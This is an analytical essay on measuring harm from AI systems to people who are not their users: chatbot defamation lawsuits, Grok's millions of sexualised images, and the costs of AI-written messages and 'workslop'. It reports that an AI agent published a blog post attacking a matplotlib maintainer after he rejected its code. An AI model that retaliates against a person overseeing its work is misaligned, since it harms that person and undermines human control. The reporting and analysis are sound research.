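Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes the Walters case, in which a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesperson for the group, had embezzled its money. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and produced the false account only after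 more queries. Riehl, the only person known to have read the account, established within about 90 minutes that it was wrong and never published it.

Riehl was unusually hard to mislead. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and knew that the lawsuit was too recent for the version he was using. The judge considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded. That is a sensible way to decide Walters's claim, but the ruling is weak evidence about whether a false statement would mislead readers without those advantages, such as a parent looking up a new teacher.

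Starbuck alleges that at least two people took Google's output more seriously. He says that a woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and that another person expressed the belief that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge's opinion on whether to dismiss the suit, summarises his claims without endorsing them. Starbuck has not identified either person, and his lawyer conceded that this could become a problem. If the account is accurate, the output at least made people wonder. But anyone who believed the output and kept away from Starbuck would not have asked him about it, so the number who approached him is a poor guide to how many believed it.

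Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of routinely inventing things. Adams let the allegation stand because a plaintiff at that stage needs only a possible case, not a probable one. An evaluator should give the number almost no weight, because a chatbot does not normally have access to records of what it told other users and can make up a user count just as it can make up a criminal conviction. Google's logs would be far better evidence, if it kept suitable ones.

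Even if Starbuck wins, the case might not settle whether anyone believed the output. Under Delaware law, he has to prove only that a reader would understand it as defamatory, not that a reader thought it was true. The Munich court also reasoned about a typical reader rather than questioning real ones. It held that people who skim an overview have no particular reason to check the links, because the text looks complete and contains no hint that it may be unreliable. That seems a reasonable guess, and researchers could test it by showing people an overview and asking what they believe.

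Readers can also infer things that an overview doesn't state. The publishers asked the court to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly. The court refused because neither overview contained that statement, though readers might infer it. A tester who checks an overview sentence by sentence would also miss the inference. Detecting it would require asking readers what they think of the company after reading the overview.

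### Did anyone treat the person worse?

Wolf River Electric's case may be the most informative about injury. PPC Land reports that the company sued after Google's Gemini produced statements about an attorney general's lawsuit that did not exist. The company cites customers it says it lost. If a customer cancelled a contract and gave the supposed lawsuit as the reason, that would be good evidence that someone read, believed and acted on the output. A general fall in sales would be much weaker evidence, since customers also leave because of prices, interest rates or a competitor's offer.

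The Munich case illustrates the same difficulty. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about the publishers' subscriptions and service, but the court found that these did not support the claims in the overview. If sales had fallen, measuring the overview's effect would have required separating customers put off by the overview from customers put off by the reviews. The court did not need to do this because it ruled on the basis that the false claims could damage the companies' reputation, and it made no finding that a customer had left.

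Starbuck's alleged injuries include fear for his family's safety. He notes that police arrested someone for threatening to kill him and that the FBI is investigating other death threats. Such threats would be among the worst injuries a false statement could cause, but Starbuck is a well-known political campaigner who also faces hostility for other reasons. To link a threat to Google's output, he would need evidence such as a message accusing him of one of the invented crimes.

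Walters, on the other hand, conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. This fits the rest of his case, because the one reader was sceptical and published nothing, so other people had little reason to treat Walters differently.

Whether a legal claim succeeds is a poor measure of injury, because areas of law differ in the harm they require. Starbuck is suing for defamation per se, which does not require a plaintiff to prove financial loss for certain serious accusations. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court held that people with false alerts in their credit files lacked the concrete harm needed to sue for damages if no outside business had seen the files. A person can complain to a European data-protection authority without showing that anyone believed the falsehood.

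Overviews can also help the people they describe. Before the Munich court ruled, Google's system had begun to show different text for the same search, with a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. A customer who had already mixed them up might have gone back to the publishers after reading it. An evaluation that counted only false statements would record zero errors for the new text and miss this possible benefit.

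### Text written for use against someone

In the cases above, nobody at the keyboard was necessarily trying to hurt the person described. Sometimes that is the purpose of the text.

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, accusing him of gatekeeping and speculating that he felt threatened. No user copied the text from a chat window to publish it.

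Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his own account of events. Commenters are not a random sample of readers, and some may have disliked the project's policy without accepting what the agent wrote about him. Still, this is a rare case in which the person described could see readers' responses and had the standing and technical knowledge to answer publicly. Someone without an audience would have found it harder to respond.

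A test of factual accuracy might have missed much of the attack, because whether Shambaugh rejected the code is easy to check, but whether he did so out of insecurity is hard to check. The Munich judges treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, but still banned it because it relied on a false connection to other firms. A tester could similarly ask what facts a hostile opinion depends on and whether they are true.

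In a lawsuit from April 2026, a woman alleges that her stalker used ChatGPT to write clinical-style reports about her. A relative or employer who would ignore an angry message might take seriously a document that looks like a psychological assessment. If the allegation is true, the false or misleading content may have come largely from what the stalker typed, which the model could not check.

A test on a list of names would probably not include this woman, and questions about her biography would not reveal the problem. A better test would ask for a professional-looking assessment of a private person, with only a hostile acquaintance's account as evidence, and record whether the model complies. That would show whether the model can produce such a report and, if the prompts resembled real requests, whether it does so in practice. To learn whether anyone believed the reports and whether they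 harmed the woman, an evaluator would have to find out who received them and what those people did afterwards, without exposing her to further danger.

### How developers respond

Developers often point out that they warn users about mistakes. In *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024), its request for judgment in the Walters case, OpenAI argued that nobody could reasonably have read the output as describing actual facts, and that Riehl had not. The court agreed, partly because Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters had compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true but tells it anyway.

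A warning can only make people less likely to believe a false statement, and only if they see it. The landlord sees the notice under the chat window, but the tenant who gets the letter does not. Google argued in Munich that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who made it, and that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In Delaware, Adams could not tell which warnings Google had shown to the people reading about Starbuck. Developers could provide better evidence by showing readers the same false claim with and without a warning and measuring how many believe it. They should also test copied text this way.

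Another common reply is that someone provoked the output. Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the chatbot's supposed admission that its makers had deliberately biased it against Starbuck. Google may well be right, and this is a fair objection to treating a contrived conversation as typical. If only a determined tester can make a system say something false, the test shows that the falsehood is possible but gives very little evidence about what the system produces in ordinary use.

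But the objection is weaker when the person who provokes the output also intends to use it. A stalker who spends an hour coaxing a report out of a chatbot still gets the report. The Munich search needed no special skill, since Google had suggested the incriminating word. Developers can investigate whether a prompt is artificial by checking their logs to see what users type.

After the Munich ruling, Google also said that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that the case involved specific and narrow errors (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). This claim is about how often the system produces errors, and it may be true. But even a low error rate can affect many people when a system produces a very large number of answers. If a system produced 100 million answers a day about people and one in 100,000 contained a damaging falsehood, there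 would be 1,000 such answers a day.

An average also doesn't show how errors cluster around particular names. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Yet the overviews connected the Munich publishers to the firms in question when none of the linked pages did. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and complained again through its online form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Keene alleges that false overviews about him continued until at least late September 2026, more than a year after the first ones.

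PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the issues in Starbuck's case mostly dealt with hallucinations in Bard, Gemini's predecessor, that the company had addressed in 2023. Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs that date from August to October 2025. If they are genuine, the 2023 fix either did not last or did not cover them. To answer people in Starbuck's position, Google would need to publish how often a falsehood comes back after someone reports it.

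The judge in the Walters case had a good reason not to hold OpenAI responsible for every mistake. Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care, and making it liable for any error regardless of care might make a large language model impossible to operate. But a developer can take every reasonable precaution and its model can still produce one false answer that an employer reads and believes, so a finding that the developer was not at fault does not show how many people were hurt.

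## People shown in sexualised synthetic images

A sexualised fake can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas a false statement about someone usually does harm only if a reader believes it. An evaluator therefore can't rule out harm by showing that the image fooled nobody. Researchers have measured this harm mainly by counting images or asking people whether they have been targeted. Their results differ even on whether women or men are targeted more often.

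### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to sexualise photos of women and children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

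The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all the images, those counts give estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images that probably showed children.

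Sampling error alone makes those totals less exact than they look. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For all sexualised images, *p* is 0.650 and the margin is 0.66 percentage points, which gives a range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million, or about 1% either way. For images of children, *p* is 0.00505 and the margin is 0.10 points, which gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or about 19% either way.

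Neither range allows for mistakes in sorting the images, which CCDH did with an AI tool. If the tool flagged every sexualised image but also 10% of the others, the true total would be about 2.82 million, which is 180,000 below the estimate and well outside the range. Mistakes matter even more for rare images. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 200 as a sexualised image of a child would produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of 20,000, roughly the number CCDH found. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH combined the tool with manual review, which should have removed many false alarms. But reviewers who check only flagged images won't find the ones the tool missed.

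A separate count suggests that the figure for children is uncertain. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected another 20,000 Grok images, from 25 December to 1 January. An AI model judged that 2% showed someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is less than a third of CCDH's 101, too large a gap for sampling error to explain. Bouchaud's dates were mostly earlier and the definition was narrower, which may explain some of the gap. The model also estimated the median age of the women in the images at 22.5, so many were close to the line between child and adult, where a small error in judging age changes the count.

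### Where the counts agree

The estimates for women are much closer. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million, The Independent reported. Its total of 3 million also includes men and children.

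| Who counted | Dates of the images examined | Images examined | What they looked for | Share of all images that showed women this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexual poses, revealing clothing and similar | About 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Images that a model judged sexual | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | About 43% |

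Three teams using different samples and definitions found nearly the same share, so one classifier's quirks are unlikely to explain the result. All three models may still have made similar mistakes. Their classifications were also based only on how an image looked, which is not enough to tell whether Grok's output had wronged anyone.

### Real people, consent and repeated targets

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH did not take users' requests into account. CCDH's total therefore combines altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Its definition of sexualised images also covers ordinary swimwear, so a holiday photo could count even if Grok changed only the background.

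Some of the real people had consented. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, which would meet the definition. Others clearly had not consented, such as a woman who told Grok to delete an image of her and never post another.

Bouchaud offers some indirect evidence on consent. Almost all posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and the author of a post is not always the person in its photo. Bouchaud also found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images and concluded that most of the others probably showed regular users or minor influencers. Some of the images may not show a real person.

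X's records could settle much of this by showing which images began as somebody else's photo, and regulators may be able to get those records. In January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The UK regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own Grok investigation in October.

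The number of victims is also unknown, because one person can appear in many images. Conger and colleagues mention an older forum for sexual deepfakes that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, 3 million images would show about 265,000 people. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio on X, where several users might alter the same woman's photo or one image might show six children. Bouchaud could count the roughly 8,500 people who had requested the 20,000 images because each had an account, but nobody has a similar list of the people in the pictures.

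### What the restrictions changed

X limited Grok's image features to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ) and added technical limits on undressing real people on 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before the technical limits could have had much effect, so it may be due to the payment rule, earlier unannounced changes or fading interest.

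The new limits did not by themselves help people who had already been depicted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce far more explicit material. The counts above include only images that Grok posted publicly on X, so if users moved to these private services, the counts would fall even if the total number of images did not.

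### Asking people

A survey counts people directly, and respondents can say whether they consented. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL surveyed about 11,000 children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries, using household samples designed to represent each country. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates from this survey that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, this was 1 child in 25.

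UNICEF likens that rate to one child in a typical classroom, but the comparison fits only the worst-affected countries. With about 1,000 children surveyed per country, a result of 4% has a margin of error of at least 1.2 points, so the true figure could be from about 1 in 36 to 1 in 19. The highest results among 11 countries also tend to be high partly by chance. However, the surveys may have missed some cases, because each included a parent or caregiver from the same household, and a child who feared that a parent would find out might have kept quiet.

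The largest adult survey is older, from mid-2023. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. They asked whether, since the respondent turned 18, anyone had created an image of them without permission in which their face or body was "digitally altered to represent them in a nude or sexual way". Overall, 8.0% said yes.

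Umbach and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, apparently based on the same survey, that put the figure at 1.2%. The difference comes largely from the wording of the questions, and a headline about "deepfake victims" could honestly use either number. The 8.0% includes any digital alteration, even a crude one made with ordinary photo software. For the 1.2%, people who had reported altered content were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Someone who had seen only a still image, or couldn't tell how it was made, would not be counted.

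Neither adult figure is comparable with UNICEF's, because the children reported on one year, while a 48-year-old adult, for example, reported on thirty. The adult survey was also done more than two years before the surge on X, so it is a poor indicator of how common the problem is now.

### Why surveys and image counts disagree about gender

In the adult survey, men were more likely than women to report altered images of themselves (9.4% versus 6.6%). In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the Grok images showing people in minimal attire were of women.

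Both results could be right. The survey covered many tools and many years, and some altered images may have been jokes among friends. Users may also make many images of relatively few women, which would raise women's share of the images without raising their share of the victims. Men may also be more likely to find out about images of themselves. In the survey, men reported more often than women that someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them, and people who receive such a threat have at least been told that an image exists.

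People can't report an image they don't know about. Let *v* be the share of people who have been depicted, *k* the share of those people who know about it, and *d* the share of those who know and say so in a survey. Ignoring mistaken reports, the share of people who report an image is *v* × *k* × *d*. If 8% report an image and only half of the people depicted know about it, the true share is at least 16%.

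*k* probably varies greatly with how someone uses the image. Many of Grok's pictures appeared in replies under people's own posts, where the person shown had a fair chance of seeing them. The person shown may never find out about a picture that someone makes in a private app and does not share. A move from public replies to private apps could therefore reduce the number of people who report being depicted, even if the true number rose.

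The case of James Strahler, an Ohio man, illustrates both situations. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a woman went to the police after she and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days, and that court records describe other messages that included AI-made sexual images of her. Strahler also posted AI-generated sexual images of local boys on a website, and the boys may have had no such warning.

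People who never learn that a sexualised synthetic image of them exists can still suffer because others have seen it. Even a perfect questionnaire would miss them, since they can't report an image they don't know about. Counting people who do not report is part of the wider problem of measuring exposure.

### Effects on the people depicted

Most of the evidence on effects concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, which covers taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, and threatening to share them. Umbach and colleagues found that 22.6% of adults had experienced some form of it. When asked about their most significant experience, 61.4% of those people reported at least one harm, most commonly to their mental health (33.4%).

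Women reported more severe effects than men. They were 1.69 times as likely to report harm to mental health, 1.55 times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Men more often said they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. An evaluation should include those answers too, but they are a reason to ask each person about the effect rather than to assume that men are unharmed.

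Many respondents said the experience had not affected them. The question about harms had no option for "no impact", but 274 people wrote comments under "other" that the researchers could code, and 74% of those described no impact. Some explained that nobody else had seen the images.

It is harder to show that the abuse caused the damage. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, so a victim's depression might come partly from other abuse in the relationship. Studies comparing victims with other people also disagree about men. In the research that Umbach and colleagues review, Ruvalcaba and Eaton found lower wellbeing among female victims than among other women, but no such difference among men. Gassó and colleagues found that men whose images had been shared were more than five times as likely as other men to show general signs of mental illness.

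The interview studies in the same review give a better sense of how the harm unfolds, describing post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts, isolation, self-blame and constant fear that it will happen again. In written answers to the survey, one young American woman said she now doubted that future partners would be trustworthy, and a Mexican man said he had lost a relationship because someone implied that an old photo was recent. People who agree to long interviews may have suffered more than most, so these accounts are good evidence of what can happen but not of how often.

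### Do synthetic images do less harm than real ones?

*Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing a synthetic image has similar effects to publishing a real one, namely public humiliation and the inability to get the material deleted. This is plausible, but the position paper reasons from a made-up example and does not compare victims of synthetic images with victims of real ones. UNICEF also insists that the harm is real, which is a sound reason to take victims seriously but doesn't show that the effects are equal.

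Synthetic sexual images may be less harmful than real ones in some ways and more harmful in others. A synthetic image doesn't reveal the person's actual body, and making one doesn't require a partner to betray their trust. The person can truthfully say that it is fake, although some viewers may not believe them and others may not care. But the person may have no idea who made it, which could leave them suspicious of everyone they know. Deleting their own intimate photos would not protect them, because an ordinary photo is enough to make a fake. Far more children worry about such images than appear in them. UNICEF found that in some countries up to two thirds of children worry about fake sexual images or videos.

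Realistic fakes might help some victims of real leaks, who can now claim more convincingly that a genuine image is synthetic. Nobody seems to know how often this works.

Umbach and colleagues may already have the data to compare people whose most significant experience involved only altered images with those whose experience involved only real ones, taking into account whether anyone had shared the images. Roughly 1,300 of their respondents reported an altered image, and the researchers asked which acts made up each person's most significant experience. The groups might be small, since 13.9% of all respondents reported at least two kinds of abuse, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence than an analogy.

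### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US federal law on these images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to offer a way to request removal, and they must take down an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this duty broadly covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088.

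The Act covers intimate images, a narrower category than CCDH's sexualised images, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it. The removal duty also depends on a request, so it doesn't help a person who doesn't know about an image.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the law. When the duty began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. It had already written to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, to remind them of the deadline. It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what people could do if a platform didn't remove an image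 within 48 hours.

In June, the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, a court sentenced Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, his sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for publishing a deepfake alone.

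Cole notes that free-speech advocates worry the 48-hour deadline invites misuse and censorship. A platform that has two days to decide, and faces a large fine for leaving an image up, may remove lawful material to be safe. That could harm other non-users, such as readers who lose access to a genuine news photo. UNICEF, by contrast, worries that removal days after a report comes too late, and wants companies to prevent the images from circulating at all. Minnesota has tried to go further by banning nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July to block that law, and Masnick (2026), a critic of both Grok and such apps, argues that the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

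To find out whether the federal law helps the people depicted, the FTC would need to know how quickly platforms remove images, how many people see them before removal, how often copies reappear, and how many removal requests are mistaken or abusive. The number of requests alone would be a poor measure, since it could rise just because more people had heard of the law.

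## People who receive AI-written messages

Unlike a person shown in a synthetic image, who may never see it, the recipient of an AI-written message sees the message but often doesn't know that AI was involved. The landlord's chatbot changes the wording of the letter, for better or worse. A tenant who learns or suspects that AI wrote the letter may think differently of the landlord. The chatbot also affects how long the tenant spends reading, checking and answering the letter.

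Most experiments on recipients add an "AI-assisted" label to some copies of a text and compare readers' reactions, which isolates the inference. Let *V*(*w*, *b*) be the tenant's opinion of the landlord after reading words *w* with belief *b* about who wrote them. A label experiment measures

*V*(AI text, told) − *V*(AI text, not told).

The landlord's decision to use a chatbot changes the words as well, so its effect is

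*V*(AI text, *b*) − *V*(own text, *b*′),

where *b* and *b*′ are whatever the tenant happens to believe in each case. Suppose the tenant would rate the landlord 4.0 out of 7 after a clumsy letter, 5.5 after the chatbot's letter and 4.8 after the same letter with a label. The label costs the landlord 0.7 points, but using the chatbot still gains 0.8, even with full disclosure.

### Labels on identical text

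In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Each participant read one message in which John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. Half the messages carried a note that AI had helped write parts of them. Participants rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale.

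| Message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with a label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The drops for thanks and apologies are large, at roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for brags and blame are not statistically significant. With about 35 people in each group, the result for brags is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.8.

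Khadpe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a label makes any message weaker evidence of the sender's character. They tested this in a separate experiment with 119 people, who rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to write as John did. The score was the "warm" rating divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way about John's warmth. Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With a label, both scored 0.50. The change was statistically significant for the apology but not for the blame, so the evidence that AI makes an unkind message seem less cold is still weak, though there is much better evidence that labels harm kind messages most.

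Participants were fairly generous about John's motives. Of the 145 reasons the researchers coded for why he had used AI, 73 were about needing help to find the right words, 11 were about laziness and 9 were about not caring. But participants who saw a label rated John as less competent (4.09 against 4.70).

In a larger study, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts with six purposes: persuading, interacting with someone, reflecting, describing, exploring an idea and imagining. Participants rated the author, were told how much of the text AI had supposedly written or edited, from 0% to 100%, and rated the author again. The researchers analysed 990 pairs of ratings.

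Readers' opinions of the author fell further the more AI was said to have contributed. Trust and likability fell most for texts meant to interact with someone, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, the drops for these texts were larger than those for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia entry, by about a third of a point for trustworthiness and half a point for likability. Readers who knew more about AI tended to react less harshly. Some comments were favourable, including 87 in which readers said AI had made the text better or easier to read.

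The design may exaggerate the effect, because asking people the same questions before and after an announcement encourages them to change their answers. Some readers changed their answers even when told that a text involved no AI, and praised the author's skill and sincerity. In fact, OpenAI's GPT-4o had written every text, with light human corrections. A chatbot also wrote Khadpe and colleagues' messages, including the unlabelled apology that earned John his highest rating for warmth.

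Both studies measured opinions of the sender, so it is hard to tell from them whether labels hurt recipients. A lower opinion mainly harms the sender. A label might deprive the recipient of the comfort of a sincere apology, or it might correct a mistaken belief that the sender had chosen every word. Neither study measured whether readers would rather have known about the AI use.

### What happens in live conversation

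Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text chat. For each person separately, they randomized whether the app offered "smart replies", short suggested answers from a Google system. Participants couldn't see whether their partner had the feature or which messages came from it. Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages people sent.

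The researchers used the random offer of smart replies as an *instrument*, meaning that they looked only at the differences in use that the offer had caused. Comparing people who used many smart replies with people who used few would be misleading, because friendlier people might also like the suggestions more. Using the instrument, they found that people saw a partner who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

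By contrast, the more someone *believed* that their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and likeable they found the partner, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. These beliefs correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so senders who hadn't used AI could still be judged less favorably because their partners suspected they had.

The benefit of actual use is better supported than the penalty for suspicion because it comes from random assignment, though its size is very uncertain. The estimate for cooperation is 15.66, with a 95% range of about 3 to 29, and it describes a jump from no smart replies to nothing but smart replies. The penalty for suspicion is only a correlation, and people who found their partner cold may have concluded for that reason that they were talking to software. The label experiments assigned the belief at random, and they show that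 believing AI was involved can lower opinions of a sender, at least for warm messages.

The benefit probably depends on the words the software supplies. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues found that negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's own did. In their first experiment, a partner's use of smart replies also led people to write more positively, even in messages they composed without help.

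The newer label studies add detail about which messages draw negative reactions, but they don't overturn this result. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, draws the same contrast between imagined scenarios and live use, and links the negative reactions mainly to the belief that the sender has handed over personal effort to a machine. However, its evidence on live use is again about smart replies, and picking "Sounds good!" from a menu is very different from having a chatbot write a condolence letter.

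An AI-written message can also make recipients suspicious of the sender's later messages. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), some employees described searching undisclosed AI work for signs of human attention and losing trust in the sender when they found none. One expected to be on guard about anything that person sent from then on. Disclosure did not always help. Another employee hated notes that asked the reader to check AI content for accuracy, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

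To separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of knowing about it, researchers could have real senders write messages with and without a chatbot, then tell a random half of the recipients which kind they received. They should ask recipients how they felt and what they did next, as well as what they thought of the sender.

### The time it takes to deal with AI-written work

The effort of writing a message limits how many arrive, and AI weakens that limit. Suppose a magazine editor gets 100 stories a week and spends five minutes on each, which takes a little over eight hours. If AI raises the number to 1,000, the editor will need almost 17 hours, even at one minute per story.

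Li and colleagues found no name for this problem in earlier lists of AI harms, so they added one, "overburdening ecosystems". The term covers AI content that pollutes a space meant for human productivity or creativity, such as a portal for stories or job applications. Several magazines closed their online portals because they were flooded with machine-written stories. Closing them protected the editors' time but also shut out writers who had never used AI.

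Maintainers of open-source software have a similar problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined requests that maintainers had called AI "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Maintainers accepted barely 1% of them, compared with 84.73% of requests in a study from before AI coding tools. Requests in both groups received about three comments on average, and maintainers typically closed them within a day.

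Each bad request therefore caused about as much discussion as an ordinary one but almost never produced anything useful. At those rates, maintainers would get one accepted change for roughly every 300 comments on slop, compared with one for every three or four comments on ordinary requests. The comparison is rough, because maintainers are more likely to call a request slop if they have already decided to reject it. The time until a request closes is also a poor measure of work, since a maintainer might spend two minutes or two hours on a request that stays open for a day.

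The study also found signs that maintainers were losing patience. They filtered more submissions automatically and rejected more without giving a reason. This saves time, but a beginner who wrote a clumsy change by hand may now get no explanation of what was wrong.

Peer reviewers, the researchers who check papers before publication, may face the same pressure. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that a flood of AI-written literature reviews is overloading them. It also warns that weak ones could cite one another and make better work harder to find, which would harm readers as well. To measure the burden on reviewers, conferences would need to know not only the number of submissions but also how many hours each paper takes and whether good papers are getting less attention.

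The most detailed figures on the time recipients lose come from offices. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% had received some in the previous month, and each case took an average of two hours to resolve. According to Fortune (2025), about half of those surveyed saw colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable or reliable.

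BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. At $186 a month for every employee, the annual total would be about $22 million, so the $9 million figure makes sense only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. Both figures rely on employees' own estimates of the time involved. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, also sells a product that it promotes as a way to get more from AI.

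*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* found the complaint less often, perhaps because its questions were different. About 19% of respondents (187 people) said AI shifted work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, sift through padding or redo the task. Some had asked a colleague a question and received a chatbot's answer they could have requested themselves.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' AI use, found that 55% of the 299 staff who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The time AI added could be more or less than this, because some of the material may have been good and reading a colleague's own writing also takes time.

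The same survey separately asked employees how much time their own AI tools had saved or lost them. Those answers leave out the hours spent on colleagues' output, so adding them up would not give the company's total saving. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a model of workflow to show more generally that productivity studies can overstate the gain from AI if they ignore rework. If AI speeds up a first draft but lets errors through, someone later has to find and fix them. For example, a report that saves its author an hour but takes up an extra ten minutes for each of eight readers wastes 20 minutes overall.

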